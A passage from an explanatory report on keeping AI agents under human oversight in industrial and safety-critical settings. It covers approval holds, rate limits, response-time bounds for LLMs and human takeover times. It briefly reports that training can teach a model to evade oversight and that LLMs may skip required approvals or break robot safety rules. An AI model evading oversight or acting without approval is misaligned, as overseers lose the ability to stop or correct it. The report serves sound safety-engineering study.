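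An undo function protects people only if it remains available long enough for a reviewer to find and assess the action. Suppose a reviewer checks the agent's actions every 15 minutes and needs 10 minutes to assess one. If the agent acts just after a check, the reviewer won't see the action for 15 minutes and may not decide whether to undo it until 25 minutes after it happened. The company could therefore delay outgoing payments by 25 minutes and let the reviewer cancel them before then. If several doubtful payments arrived together, the delay would have to be longer.

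Some actions look reversible but have effects that cannot be undone. An agent can close a valve that it opened by mistake, but it cannot recover the gas that escaped. It can correct a wrong price on a website, but customers may already have bought at that price. Engineers therefore have to classify actions by their consequences, and the same command may need approval in one situation but not in another.

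The hold also has to be enforced outside the agent, because an LLM may ignore an instruction to ask first. Nannini and colleagues warn that training can teach a model to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this. If an agent only has to summarise emails, its software connection should let it read them but not send or delete any. An agent that prepares payments does not need access to the command that releases them.

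### Continuing with independent steps

Holding one action need not stop everything else. Nannini and colleagues propose that the control software track which steps depend on which and suspend only those that need the held action's result. Once a person has decided, the software checks the suspended steps against current data before running them.

Suppose a maintenance agent has to order a pump, book a technician for the delivery date, and write two reports. The order takes 1 minute, the booking takes 2, and the reports take 6 in total. A manager needs 10 minutes to approve the order. If the agent stops while it waits, the work takes 10 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 19 minutes. If it writes the reports during the wait, the work takes 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 minutes. The manager still has 10 minutes to decide, and the shorter delay gives the company less reason to remove the approval step.

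The danger is that two steps can affect the same equipment without exchanging any data. For example, one branch of a plan might raise the gas supply pressure while another takes a relief valve out of service for maintenance. If the software holds only the pressure increase, the maintenance goes ahead, and a manager might then approve the increase without knowing that the valve is out of service. The list of dependencies therefore has to include physical ones, which requires knowledge of the plant. Nannini and colleagues' proposal comes from a legal analysis, not an experiment, so it is unclear how well software could track these dependencies in practice.

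### Limiting the size and rate of changes

Continuous adjustments are hard to approve one at a time. Designers can instead limit how fast the agent makes them, so that a person can reverse an unwanted change before it does harm.

Suppose an agent adjusts the temperature set point of a chemical reactor. If it moves the set point at a rate r, and the operator needs a time T to notice the change, understand it and reverse it, the set point moves by r × T in the meantime. This must not exceed D, the largest tolerable deviation:

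r × T ≤ D, so r ≤ D / T.

If an error of 3 °C is tolerable and the operator needs 10 minutes to respond, the agent may move the set point by at most 3 / 10 = 0.3 °C per minute. If the correction takes another 5 minutes to have any effect, the total delay is 15 minutes and the limit falls to 0.2 °C per minute. If the operator responds in 10 minutes but the set point is already 1 °C too high, only 2 °C of the tolerance remains, so the limit is also 0.2 °C per minute.

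The limit must hold over every 10-minute period, whenever that period starts. If the rule allowed 3 °C in each fixed 10-minute block, the agent could move the set point by 3 °C in minute 9 and by another 3 °C in minute 11. The set point would then have moved 6 °C before the operator had time to respond to the first change.

A rate limit also depends on someone watching. At 0.3 °C per minute, an unattended agent could move the set point by 144 °C in eight hours. A size limit prevents this. For example, the agent might have to stop once the set point is 3 °C away from the last value a person approved. A size limit alone would be safe but restrictive, since the agent might have to ask for approval again every 10 minutes. When an operator is present, the rate limit lets the agent work over a wider range.

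The same formula works for money. If a company can tolerate a loss of €5,000 and needs 20 minutes to notice and stop a series of bad payments, the agent may spend at most €250 per minute. That allows one payment of €499 about every two minutes. Stock exchanges similarly gain time by pausing trading after sharp price movements.

These limits also slow down useful corrections. If the reactor needs a set point 6 °C lower, the agent takes 20 minutes to reach it. Designers can permit faster changes in the safe direction, but they first have to know which direction is safe. Cooling a reactor usually makes it safer, yet in some processes a cold reactor accumulates unreacted chemicals that later react all at once.

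### Adding physical buffer

Engineers can also change the process so that a failure develops more slowly. A larger tank takes longer to overflow, and a narrower pipe lets in less gas when a valve fails.

This method has practical limits. If an operator needed 10 minutes to decide before the gas vessel's equipment acted, the pressure would have to take 602.6 s to rise the 3 bar from the trip point to the limit, so it could rise by only 0.005 bar per second instead of 0.5. With the same inflow, the vessel would have to be about 100 times as large and would contain about 100 times as much gas, which would make a rupture far worse.

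Slowing a machine down is often more practical. If a person needs one second to press the stop button, the robot described earlier travels 2.66 m before stopping when it is moving at 2 m/s, but only 0.57 m at 0.5 m/s. Every journey takes four times as long at the lower speed, so a company might slow the robot only where people are present.

### The objection that oversight becomes nominal

Several papers from 2026 question whether people can oversee agents in these ways. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that effective oversight is hard when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several interact. They say Article 14 naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse its actions.

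They have specific doubts about two tools, kill switches and rollbacks. A kill switch, as they define it, shuts a system down when a certain event occurs, so its designers must foresee that event. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm without triggering the switch. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may be impossible after an irreversible action.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. They add that switching off one component may not stop a process that runs on several machines or in several organisations. An organisation may also hesitate to switch off a system its essential services depend on.

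Mitchell and colleagues write that agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them properly, and that people who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention. The problem may also reinforce itself. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, they may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

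Simple arithmetic supports the objection. An agent that proposes one action per second produces 3,600 an hour. A reviewer who needs 30 s for each can assess 120 an hour. If every action needs approval, either the agent works at a thirtieth of its speed or the reviewer approves most actions without reading them.

### Where to place intervention points

This is a strong argument against asking a person to approve every action, but a much weaker one against asking them to approve a few well-chosen actions. If only 2 per cent of the agent's 3,600 actions an hour need approval, the reviewer has 72 to assess, which takes 36 minutes.

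The critics themselves recommend being selective. Sienicki and Sienicki would use restricted permissions and automatic checks to keep most activity within bounds, and direct people's attention to decisions that could have greater impact. Mitchell and colleagues suggest requiring explicit verification before consequential steps, defining in advance what an agent may do alone, and presenting related actions together so that a reviewer can judge the whole change. They would also have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which makes it harder to agree out of habit.

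Reviewing actions together could also expose a harmful combination that no single action would reveal. But the reviewer must see the actions before they take effect to prevent the harm.

The doubts about rollback are likewise a reason to hold irreversible actions rather than rely on reversing them later. The objection to kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones, because a person with a stop button can react to something no designer foresaw, if they notice it in time. Engineers can stop a process that runs on many machines by placing the control at a point every action must pass through. If 50 agents make payments through one gateway, pausing the gateway stops all the payments, and nobody has to find out which agent caused the problem.

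Someone still has to decide which actions need approval, and they may get it wrong. A rule can cover all payments or all deletions so that nobody has to identify the harmful ones in advance, but it then holds many harmless ones for approval too, and the company will be tempted to relax it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be costly and takes away some of the autonomy that makes agents valuable.

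### When waiting is dangerous

All of these methods assume that the process can safely wait, but an emergency trip cannot. In the gas vessel, an operator would have only 3.4 s to approve the trip.

Article 14 requires only that oversight be appropriate and proportionate, so it does not require such an approval. Nannini and colleagues also want providers to document what happens if an action is not taken, including how urgent the action is. For the vessel, that assessment would rule out waiting for approval before the trip but not before the restart.

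Slower emergencies allow a compromise in which a person can decide until a deadline, after which the system acts by itself. Suppose a reactor will reach its temperature limit in 20 minutes, and emergency cooling needs 5 minutes to stop the rise. The operator has 15 minutes, minus a safety margin, to find a gentler remedy. If they don't, the emergency cooling starts automatically, which may ruin the batch but prevents an explosion.

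This compromise requires a safe fallback action. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a shutdown can itself create a greater hazard, particularly when essential services depend on the system. They recommend independent fallback systems, rehearsed procedures for switching to them, and staff who keep the skills to run the service without the agent. With these measures, a hospital may be able to stop an agent it relies on, but it has to prepare them long before the emergency.

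The power grid is a harder case. If supply falls so quickly that the grid must disconnect a district within a second, nobody has time to choose which one. Officials can rank the districts beforehand, and an operator can decide when to restore power. But the grid will disconnect the first district on the list even if an emergency shelter opened there that morning.

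## Can an agent's response time be guaranteed?

Safety engineers want proof that a response can never take longer than a stated time. Many developers of AI systems instead offer measurements, for example that 99 responses in 100 arrived within 50 ms. They have a practical reason. According to *DARIS* (2025), which presents a scheduler for neural networks, designs that rely on worst-case execution times often waste computing capacity or use overly pessimistic estimates. But that scheduler is for soft deadlines, and the dispute is about whether anyone can prove a useful upper bound on a learned agent's response time when deadlines are hard.

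### Bounding one computation

Proving that an agent will respond in time begins with the worst-case execution time, the longest a computation can take when it runs without interruption. No method can bound this time for every program, because some programs never finish and no general test can identify them all. Programmers of real-time systems avoid this problem by limiting how many times each loop can repeat. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, describes tools that can then find a bound without running the program. Such a tool maps the possible paths through the program, calculates how long each step can take on the processor, and searches for the slowest path.

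Suppose a control program needs at most 0.1 ms to read its sensors. It then repeats a calculation up to 200 times, at no more than 5 µs each, and finishes with one of two branches, which take at most 0.4 ms and 0.9 ms. The program therefore takes at most 0.1 + 200 × 0.005 + 0.9 = 2.0 ms. If an engineer ran it 10,000 times and the longer branch never ran, the slowest run would take no more than 1.5 ms. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that measurements generally underestimate the worst case in this way, although most of industry relied on them at the time of their survey.

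Modern processors make the analysis harder because they keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory, and an instruction can take far longer if its data is not there. Assuming the slowest outcome at every step can still give a bound that is too low. On one Motorola processor, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower, because the processor used the time saved to fetch the wrong instructions in advance. If an analysis tool cannot determine what the cache contains, it has to account for many possibilities, and the resulting bound may be far above any time that occurs in practice.

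### Adding the interruptions

When several tasks share a processor, engineers give each one a priority. An urgent task can preempt a less urgent one, which means that it interrupts it and runs first. A task's response time is therefore its own execution time plus the time taken by interruptions. Davis, Zabos and Burns, in *Efficient Exact Schedulability Tests for Fixed Priority Real-Time Systems*, set out the standard calculation, which in its simplest form is

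R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ.

R is the worst-case response time and C is the task's own worst-case execution time. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which runs for at most Cⱼ once every Tⱼ. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number of interruptions. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the tasks become ready at the same moment.

R appears on both sides because a longer response leaves time for more interruptions, which lengthen it further. Engineers start with R = C and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing or passes the deadline.

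Suppose a processor runs a control task that takes 2 ms every 10 ms, a safety monitor that takes 5 ms every 25 ms, and a learned model that takes 20 ms every 100 ms. The control task has the highest priority and the model has the lowest. Each task must finish before its next run is due. The calculation for the model goes as follows.

| Current estimate | Control task interrupts | Monitor interrupts | New estimate |
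|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 2 times (4 ms) | once (5 ms) | 29 ms |
| 29 ms | 3 times (6 ms) | 2 times (10 ms) | 36 ms |
| 36 ms | 4 times (8 ms) | 2 times (10 ms) | 38 ms |
| 38 ms | 4 times (8 ms) | 2 times (10 ms) | 38 ms |

The model always finishes within 38 ms. The other two tasks use 40 ms of every 100 ms, which leaves at most 60 ms for the model. If the model needed 70 ms of processing time, its estimated response time would rise to 99 ms and then to 110 ms, past the 100 ms deadline.

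Even if the slower model never finishes, the control task still finishes within 2 ms and the monitor within 7 ms. Engineers can therefore guarantee a safeguard's timing without knowing how long the model it supervises will take. AgileThinker, the game-playing agent that pairs a slow model with a fast one, reserves time for its fast model in a similar way. But that model is also an LLM, and nobody has proved that it will finish within the reserved time.

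All this depends on preemption. Davis and colleagues add a blocking time to the formula for cases where a less urgent task holds a resource that a more urgent one needs. If nothing could interrupt the 20 ms model run, the control task might wait 20 ms and finish after 22 ms, 12 ms late. Splitting the model run into pieces of at most 8 ms would solve the problem, because the control task would finish within 10 ms and the monitor within 17 ms.

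Most large neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), highly parallel chips that receive work from a program in pieces called kernels. Most GPUs with closed designs, including NVIDIA's, do not let users preempt a kernel after submitting it, according to *Hummingbird* (2026). *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) notes that giving some kernels a higher priority is also unreliable, and presents a worst-case analysis that does not rely on priorities. It is usually simpler to run the control task and the monitor on a processor the model doesn't use.

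### Fixed networks and language models

A neural network of fixed size performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker, 2024) explains that such a network has no branches that depend on the data, so a compiler can plan the whole computation in advance. If a network has 20 layers, and each needs at most 0.2 ms to load its data and 0.8 ms to compute, one run takes at most 20 ms. The computation is harder to plan if the network skips layers for easy inputs.

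An LLM repeats a similar computation for every token, but the number of tokens varies. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the length of the prompt is known in advance, but the length of the answer is unknown until the LLM has finished. The LLM chooses each token partly at random and stops when it chooses the one that marks the end. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that answer lengths are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long answers are rare but still occur often enough to matter.

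An LLM's response time usually has an upper bound, because the model's design limits how much text it can handle (*Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, 2026). If that limit is 8,000 tokens and each token takes at most 20 ms, the answer will arrive within 160 s. This bound is correct but far too long to be useful for fast control, and a typical answer of 50 tokens would take at most 1 s. A developer can lower the bound to 0.6 s by stopping the model after 30 tokens.

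But as the real-time games showed, an answer that stops halfway may be unusable. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) tested a small LLM that wrote JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. With ordinary token limits, only 3 of 90 outputs were valid. With a rule that made the output fit the remaining token budget, all 90 were valid. On a harder test with nested structures, the rule raised the number of valid outputs from 2 to 54 out of 61. A command in a valid format can still be the wrong command, but the rule removes one objection to token limits.

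Other software has to enforce the time limit, because LLMs are poor judges of their own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested models from four families on 68 tasks and found that their estimates of how long they would take were four to seven times too long.

### Hardware with predictable timing

Even a fixed-size network can take longer than expected if it has to wait for memory. On an ordinary chip, several processor cores share the same memory and delay one another. Kirschner and colleagues' design gives each core its own memory, and a single management core moves data between them on a timetable that the compiler sets in advance, so the cores never compete for memory. The timetable also allows for the slowest response from the main memory, so engineers can add the separate time bounds together to get one for the whole network.

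The 2024 paper contained no measurements. In *MultiVic*, Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) built the processor on a reconfigurable chip and used it to multiply two large matrices, the main operation in many neural networks. They ran the test 100 times on each version and found very little variation. They have not yet run a whole network because the compiler that would plan the timetable is unfinished.

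The prototype is also slow. Its best version takes about 4.3 s to do roughly 1.07 billion multiplications. An LLM with a billion parameters needs about that many for each token, so on this prototype it would produce about one token every four seconds. A purpose-built chip would be faster, but for now this approach suits small networks much better than LLMs.

Engineers can also make the timing of ordinary GPUs more regular. A computer's main processor, the CPU, normally starts each piece of GPU work and waits for the result, so any delay in the operating system affects every cycle. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that is started once and keeps running on the GPU, where it checks for new camera images, processes them and sends out the results. In a test with a camera and a display, this reduced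 the jitter in software processing from 1.70 ms to 0.01 ms, and the jitter of the whole path, from light entering the camera to the image on the display, from 4.83 ms to 0.66 ms.

NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, took these measurements, and they do not prove a bound on response time. Sinha and colleagues argue that a fixed loop on the GPU would be easier to analyse than a series of separate requests from the CPU, which seems right.

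### A medical device under load

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) shows how much other software can delay a fixed-size network. Swami ran MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on a single-board computer, once on its CPU and once on its GPU. The test assumed a hypothetical medical device that had to produce a result every 100 ms. Swami then loaded the computer with other work, including heavy CPU use, disk writes and four Bluetooth connections.

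| Where the network ran | Other load | Average latency | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | none | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU | CPU 25% busy | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU | combined | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |
| GPU | none | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| GPU | combined | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |

The CPU gave the same answers with and without the load, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Testing average latency would also have missed it when the CPU was 25 per cent busy, because the average was a third of the limit while the slowest responses already exceeded it.

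The GPU results are encouraging, but Swami reports percentiles, which don't guarantee a maximum response time. The two versions also used different software and numerical precision, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from separating the GPU from the other work. Running up to four other networks on the same GPU caused no noticeable delay, but *Hummingbird* describes serious interference when two heavy applications share a GPU, so this result may hold only for small networks.

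### Language models in charge of a robot

In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested LLMs that choose a humanoid robot's actions. Each LLM received 100 scripted commands per session, along with simulated sensor readings and five safety rules. One rule requires the robot to stop moving if its camera disconnects, and the researchers allowed 500 ms for this. The table gives the latency per command and the number of rule violations over five sessions in which the LLM received the full conversation history.

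| Model | Median | 95th percentile | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (cloud) | 4.4 s | 13.0 s | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (cloud) | 4.9 s | 9.9 s | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (cloud) | 5.9 s | 8.5 s | 0 |
| qwen3:8b (local) | 1.26 s | 1.66 s | 156 |

Even the fastest cloud model took an order of magnitude longer than the 500 ms window. Bajrami and colleagues write that this was true of every model, but the local one took only about two and a half times as long as the window. The local model also broke the rules far more often than the others. The latencies include the sensor queries and other tool calls needed to answer a command, and any waiting when a provider limited requests. Faster models exist, including the decision models that answered in under a second in the real-time games described earlier.

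In an earlier run, Claude's median latency also rose within the session, from 17.6 s early on to 85.0 s late, because it had to reprocess the growing conversation for every command. Reusing the unchanged part of the prompt avoided most of this delay.

A token limit does not bound the response time of an agent that can call its tools repeatedly. When the camera failed while a person stood close to the robot, Gemini issued the stop command hundreds of times and never finished its answer, which left the robot unresponsive. Bajrami and colleagues then limited Gemini to 20 tool calls per command, a limit it later reached 21 times. If each call took up to 0.6 s, 20 calls could take 12 s. The researchers conclude that fixed monitors on board the robot must enforce any rule with a short deadline.

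### What measurements can establish

Testing cannot rule out a missed deadline, but it can show that one is unlikely. If a system misses its deadline with probability p, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. After 300 runs without a miss, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the system misses fewer than 1 deadline in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in a million would take about three million runs without a miss, or about three and a half days at ten runs a second.

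*Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) used far fewer runs. Its LLM advises a simulated driver and can brake the car. The researchers limited its answers to 30 tokens, timed each of three models 300 times, and used each model's slowest run as its deadline: 186 ms for the smallest model, 250 ms for the middle one and 613 ms for the largest. Some responses in the driving tests were still late. Even if conditions stay the same, the next run has a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all 300 timed runs. At ten runs a second, that would mean a missed deadline about every 30 s.

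Prahlad and colleagues found that the LLM took longer to respond when the driver's behaviour and the car's speed were changing quickly. Late responses may therefore cluster in emergencies, where they do the most harm, and this is the best argument against relying on measurements. Tests under easier conditions can miss late responses; Swami's network, for example, would have passed three million runs on an idle CPU.

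Supporters of measurement can reply that safety engineers already accept a small risk of failure from valves and sensors, so they need not demand perfection from software. This reply is weaker the more often the system acts. A controller that responds ten times a second would miss a deadline about every 28 hours if one response in a million were late. For a safety function that acts once a year, the same miss rate would hardly matter compared with the chance of a stuck valve.

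Developers of LLM services often work to much looser standards. *Predict-then-Diffuse* (2026) describes a method that sets the length of an answer in advance and repeats the work if the answer doesn't fit. Repeats fell from 1.43 to 0.1 per cent of requests, which left the worst case "statistically contained". At ten requests a second, that is still one repeat every 100 s on average. *VelServe* (2026) includes a test in which the deadline grows by 150 ms for every token after the first. If the first token is due within 1 s, a 100-token answer can take 15.85 s and still count as on time. This makes sense for a person reading a chatbot's answer, but when pressure is rising in a vessel, the deadline can't be extended to fit a longer answer.

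### The gas vessel with a model in the chain

If the chain included an LLM call, the gas vessel's valve would close in time with Zakerian's median call of 2.8 s but not with a slow one of 4.3 s. Even the median call would bring the total to 5.4 s, which exceeds the half rule's limit whether it is counted from the trip (3 s) or from the failure (5 s).

If time is counted from the trip, the rule leaves only 0.4 s for a model, because the equipment itself takes 2.6 s. Swami's image classifier took about 11 ms on the GPU, so a network of that size would add little to the total. Judging by their slowest timed runs, the two smaller models in the driving coach would also fit, but the largest would not. However, the smallest model's instructions failed to stop the simulated car at a stop sign.

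The half rule's margin, meant for ageing valves, may also be too small for an LLM. The rule only allows for a doubling over ten years, but Claude's latency in the humanoid test grew almost fivefold within one session.

### What would settle the dispute

For fixed-size networks, the missing evidence is a proven bound on the response time of a complete, useful network, from sensor reading to output command. Other researchers could then test the bound by running the network under the heaviest load they could create, and a single slower response would disprove it. Kirschner and colleagues' processor could provide such a test once its compiler is ready, and nothing in the published work suggests that a small network would fail.

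Guaranteeing an LLM's response time would require a proven maximum time per token on hardware it does not share, and outside software that limits its tokens and tool calls. This looks feasible for a small model that runs locally. Showing that the LLM still makes good decisions within those limits is harder. A cloud model also depends on a network and on other customers' requests, which the plant does not control, so a proof is unrealistic unless the provider reserves capacity and a connection for the plant.

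If a verified fallback can take over when the model is late, the plant needs proof of response time only for the monitor, the fallback and the switch to it. Measurements are enough for the model, because a late answer reduces production but doesn't endanger anyone. Engineers would still have to agree on how many late answers they can accept, and test the model under emergency load, when every alarm in the plant may be sending it data at once.

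## How long does a person need to intervene?

A person waiting for a light can press a button about a quarter of a second after it comes on. For a rare fault in a nuclear plant, safety analysts may allow the operators 26 minutes. The operators get more time because they have a lot to understand and decide when diagnosing the fault, whereas pressing the button takes almost no thought.

An operator must notice the alarm, understand the problem, decide what to do and act within the time available, which is 3.4 s for the gas vessel. If looking at the alarm takes 1 s, checking the pressure trend 5 s, deciding 1 s and pressing a button 1 s, the operator needs 8 s. A better button could save at most 1 s, so the operator would still be too late.

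### Reacting to an expected signal

Psychologists measure simple reaction time by asking people to make one known response to one expected signal. In the 19th century, Francis Galton reported times below 190 ms for young people (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015, *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*). Recent large studies have found longer times, partly because the computers that measure them add delays. *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time* cites earlier results of 231 to 397 ms for visual signals.

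A person's reaction time also varies from one trial to the next. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* cites mean reaction times of 200 to 600 ms and standard deviations of up to 100 ms, with a long tail of slow responses that may come from distraction or fatigue. Even a 200 ms reaction is far too slow for ITER's millisecond interlocks.

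### Choosing among several responses

People take longer when they have to choose a response. The psychologist William Hick described the relation in *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952). In the form now known as Hick's law, the reaction time is

RT = a + b × log₂(n + 1),

where n is the number of equally likely signals, each with its own response. The constant a covers the work that doesn't depend on the choice, such as moving a finger, and b is the time added each time n + 1 doubles. The 1 allows for the person's uncertainty about whether any signal will appear.

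With illustrative values of 0.2 s for a and 0.15 s for b, responding to one possible signal takes 0.2 + 0.15 × log₂2 = 0.35 s. With seven possible signals, the response takes 0.2 + 0.15 × log₂8 = 0.65 s, and with 15 it takes 0.80 s. Practice and a natural match between signal and response, such as a lever that moves towards the light, both reduce b.

The formula applies only when the person already knows which response goes with each signal. The operators of a plant with 15 possible faults can't choose among them in 0.80 s, because several faults may set off the same alarm.

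### Taking over an automated car

Researchers have measured driver takeovers in automated cars more often than most other human interventions. An automated car typically issues a takeover request, which is a sound, light or vibration signalling the driver to resume control. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

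The largest meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in simulators. The studies reported the average takeover time for each of 520 experimental conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s and a standard deviation of 1.45 s. The standard deviation measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers.

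Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Driver holds a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver does a hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Car issues a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
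| Request includes sound instead of being only visual | −1.41 s (five or fewer studies) |

The time budget is how long the driver has to take over before the car reaches its limits. Drivers with a longer budget take longer to respond. In one study with a 60 s countdown, they took 19.8 s on average, presumably longer than they needed. Takeover time therefore depends on when drivers are willing to take over as well as how quickly they can, a distinction that Zhang and colleagues want researchers to study further.

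Drivers can take the wheel before they are ready to drive, so hurrying doesn't solve the problem. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a UK simulator study, tested drivers who had been reading, eating, doing puzzles or using phones. British rules for the first approved self-driving system require a takeover within 10 s, but the participants didn't know about this limit and had up to 30 s to respond. Many responded quickly, but some took longer than 10 s.

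Drivers using phones often took over quickly without stopping what they were doing. At one of the two test sites, only 12 per cent of those playing a game on a handheld phone fully stopped and put it away after the request, compared with 83 per cent at the other. Drivers at both sites rarely checked their mirrors. A test that measures only the time to the first touch of the wheel would count many of these takeovers as successes.

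Designers also have to allow for slow drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 s. In one of the experiments it lists, young drivers with no other task took 3.32 s on average in medium traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.44 s. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of slow times, about one driver in 44 would take more than the 7 s the experiment allowed.

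Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. Across the studies they compared, the suggested time budgets exceeded the average takeover time of 2.65 s by about 6 s. They also warn against very long budgets, because a driver who sees no danger may treat an early request as a false alarm.

Some cars on the road have given much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars prompted the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane. Half a second is enough for a simple reaction to an expected signal, but a driver who first has to find out what is wrong will almost certainly react too late.

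### After the driver begins to act

The danger can keep growing after a driver has started to respond. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from 364 drivers on real roads. It measures time to collision, the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the gap was still closing when the assistance system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five.

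The reason is that braking takes time to build up. If the gap is s and the closing speed is c, the time to collision starts to rise only when the driver's car is decelerating faster than the car in front by more than c² / s. With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the time to collision is 4 s, and the difference in deceleration must exceed 5² / 20 = 1.25 m/s². With lighter braking, the car slows but the time to collision keeps falling.

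When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou stress that this isn't a reaction time, because about two thirds of the drivers who braked or steered had begun before the switch-off. They estimate that half of the 2,031 conflicts took longer than 2.1 s to resolve and about a quarter took longer than 5 s. An overseer's response time has to include this recovery as well as the time taken to first press the pedal.

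### Answering an alarm

After an alarm, a control-room operator may have to check other instruments or send someone to look at the equipment. Suppose a storage tank's high-level alarm sounds when the level is 30 cm below the rim and rising by 2 cm per minute. The operator has 15 minutes. Noticing the alarm takes 1 minute, checking a second gauge takes 4, deciding takes 1, and walking to a valve and closing it takes 6. That leaves 3 minutes to spare, so the tank will overflow if another alarm keeps the operator busy for 5 minutes first.

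Industry guidance recommends allowing operators 20 to 30 minutes to respond to safety alarms, which leaves room for such complications. This is a planning allowance, so designers can't use it to predict how fast a particular operator will respond.

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response, and the valve or other equipment the operator uses as one safety function. If a plant relies on the function to prevent or limit a major accident, the alarm needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one.

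Further requirements depend on how much the plant claims the alarm and operator reduce the risk. If it claims a factor of up to 10, HSE's inspectors apply the British alarm standard and HSE's own guidance on low-integrity safety functions. If it claims more than 10, the alarm and operator count as a safety instrumented system, and inspectors also expect the plant to follow the British edition of IEC 61511. The whole chain, including the person, must then finish within the process safety time and fail less than one time in ten when called on.

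The operator's reliability limits how much a safety function that relies on human response can reduce risk. If an operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten and the equipment fails once in 100, the function works with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. It fails in about 10.9 per cent of cases and cuts the risk by a factor of about 9.2. Better equipment can't raise the factor above 10. If the operator also fails only once in 100 alarms, the factor rises to about 50.

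HSE doesn't say which failure rate to use, and warns that methods for estimating human reliability need expert users. In 1982, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were considering whether plants should automate more operator actions. NRC's *Item B-17* reports that they assumed practised operators would fail about once in 100 demands under the stress of the first response and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. NRC eventually closed the question without a new requirement, because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed the concern.

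### Credited times in nuclear plants

In a nuclear safety analysis, the credited time is the point after which designers may count on operators to act. Designers can set it using the 30-minute rule or ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard that adds a time for diagnosis to a time for action.

Lee, Lee and colleagues applied the 1994 edition to Korean reactors in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (2014). The times depend on how often engineers expect an event to occur at one reactor. In the table, n is the number of separate manipulations, such as closing a valve or starting a pump.

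| Class of event | Expected frequency | Diagnosis | Action | Total when n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate frequency | at least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + n min | 7 min |
| Infrequent | once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + n min | 14 min |
| Limiting fault | less than once in 100 years | 20 min | 5 + n min | 26 min |

A limiting fault that needs five manipulations would take 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 minutes. Lee and colleagues trace the figures to 1984 simulator measurements pooled from several plants and set at the 95 per cent level, so most crews should be faster.

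Lee and colleagues concluded that analysts could assume operator action from 7, 14 or 26 minutes after the event begins, depending on the class, instead of the 30 minutes that Korean licensing analyses used for every class. They call these minimum start times, but they define the action interval as lasting until the operators have finished. Treating the figures as start times is therefore slightly more cautious than the method requires.

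How an event is classified can matter as much as how fast the operators act. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor's main circuit. Korean analyses class this as a moderate-frequency event, which would give 7 minutes. The American design on which the Korean plants are based classes it as infrequent, which would give 14 minutes for the same valve and operators.

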